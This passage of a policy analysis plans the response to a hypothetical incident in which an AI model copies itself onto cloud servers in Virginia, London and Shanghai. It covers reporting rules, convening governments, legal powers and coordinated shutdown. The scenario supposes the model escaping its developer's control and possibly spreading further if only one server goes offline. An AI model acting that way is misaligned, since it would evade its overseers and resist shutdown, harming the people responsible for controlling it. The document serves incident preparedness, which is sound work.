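| Search finished after | 120 (Wednesday, 6 p.m.) | 75 (Monday, 9 p.m.) |

The clock starts when the engineer finds the copies, so the table leaves out detection. The model might have been running for weeks.

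On Friday night the developer's on-call staff meet on their own initiative. They can stop the company's own tests, but the rented servers belong to cloud companies. Those companies could probably suspend the accounts under their own contracts, without waiting for a government. This may be the fastest option, though each company would first have to be sure the caller was genuine. If only the company in Virginia acted, the model might react by spreading from the servers in London and Shanghai.

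The developer may not have to tell any government that night. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and within 15 days otherwise, as Zhang and colleagues explain. Nobody has been hurt, so a cautious lawyer might advise waiting for more facts. New York's 72-hour rule does not apply until January. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and this scenario would be over by then. The developer would also have to remember to preserve its logs and ask the cloud companies to do the same. It would decide for itself when to lift any pause it imposed.

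By Saturday morning the developer has confirmed that the model is its own and decided to call Washington and London. Britain has the clearest rules for what happens next. Officials are on duty, the Prime Minister's office decides whether COBR meets, the Cabinet Office leads until it is clear which department should, and a secretariat takes minutes. In Washington, the national security adviser could convene the Principals Committee but doesn't have to, and the Super Intelligence Force cannot give orders. The channel between Washington and Beijing has no publicly named contact. Under these arrangements, no one is responsible for bringing the three governments together, so convening takes 22 hours in the first column. A shared list of duty officers would save most of that time.

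On Sunday the three governments need three different legal powers. Congress has not passed the AI Kill Switch Act. Export controls restrict whom a developer may serve, and this developer isn't serving anyone, so US officials would probably have to ask the cloud company in Virginia to cooperate. British ministers could make emergency regulations if the danger was serious enough and existing law was inadequate. China has a general Emergency Response Law, but it would help only in Shanghai.

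Someone must also choose when to disconnect the three servers, because they should go offline together. Gruetzemacher proposes agreeing in advance on simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, mainly for accidents in which no AI system is working against its operators, but the idea would help here too. For example, the developer's home government could propose a time, and the other governments would have two hours to accept or object. The first order should be to disconnect the servers and preserve them as evidence, because officials could reconnect them after a false alarm but could not recover erased evidence.

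The hardest question on Sunday is whether to tell Beijing. Wasil and colleagues want governments to protect the weights of powerful models and to warn each other quickly. Here the two aims conflict. Only Chinese authorities can quickly order the Shanghai server offline, but a warning would tell them where to find a copy of an unreleased American model, and they might keep it. If Chinese agents stole the model, the warning would also reveal that Washington knew about the theft.

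Washington should probably still tell them. They can already reach the copy, and leaving it running could be worse for both countries if the model escaped by itself. But an American committee meeting for the first time could easily spend all of Sunday on this question. The committee should settle the general policy before an emergency, with someone assigned to argue the other side, so that only the exceptions are left to decide on the day.

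The orders go out on Monday morning, and by 2 p.m. all three cloud companies have confirmed that the known copies are offline. The news has probably leaked by then. No rule determines which government should speak first, so the developer might explain the incident to the public before any government does.

The search for other copies takes until Wednesday evening, and nobody can be certain that it found them all. This makes it hard to apply Gruetzemacher's rule that restrictions should stay until checks confirm the threat is gone. Failing to find a fourth copy would make a remaining threat less likely but wouldn't rule it out. Officials would have to decide how thorough a search was enough, and they would do better to decide before fatigue could affect their judgment.

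British emergency regulations would lapse within 30 days, but a cloud company's suspension under its own contract might have no end date. A reasonable compromise would be for every restriction to expire after a week unless the decider renewed it in writing and attached the search results.

By Wednesday evening, COBR has minutes, US agencies have whatever they wrote down, and the developer and the cloud companies have logs. No government has a duty to combine these records, so a later inquiry in one country might never learn why another country took a day to answer. The developer could prevent much of this by starting a shared log when it makes its first call on Friday. Each entry would need only the time, the caller, what they knew and what they asked for.
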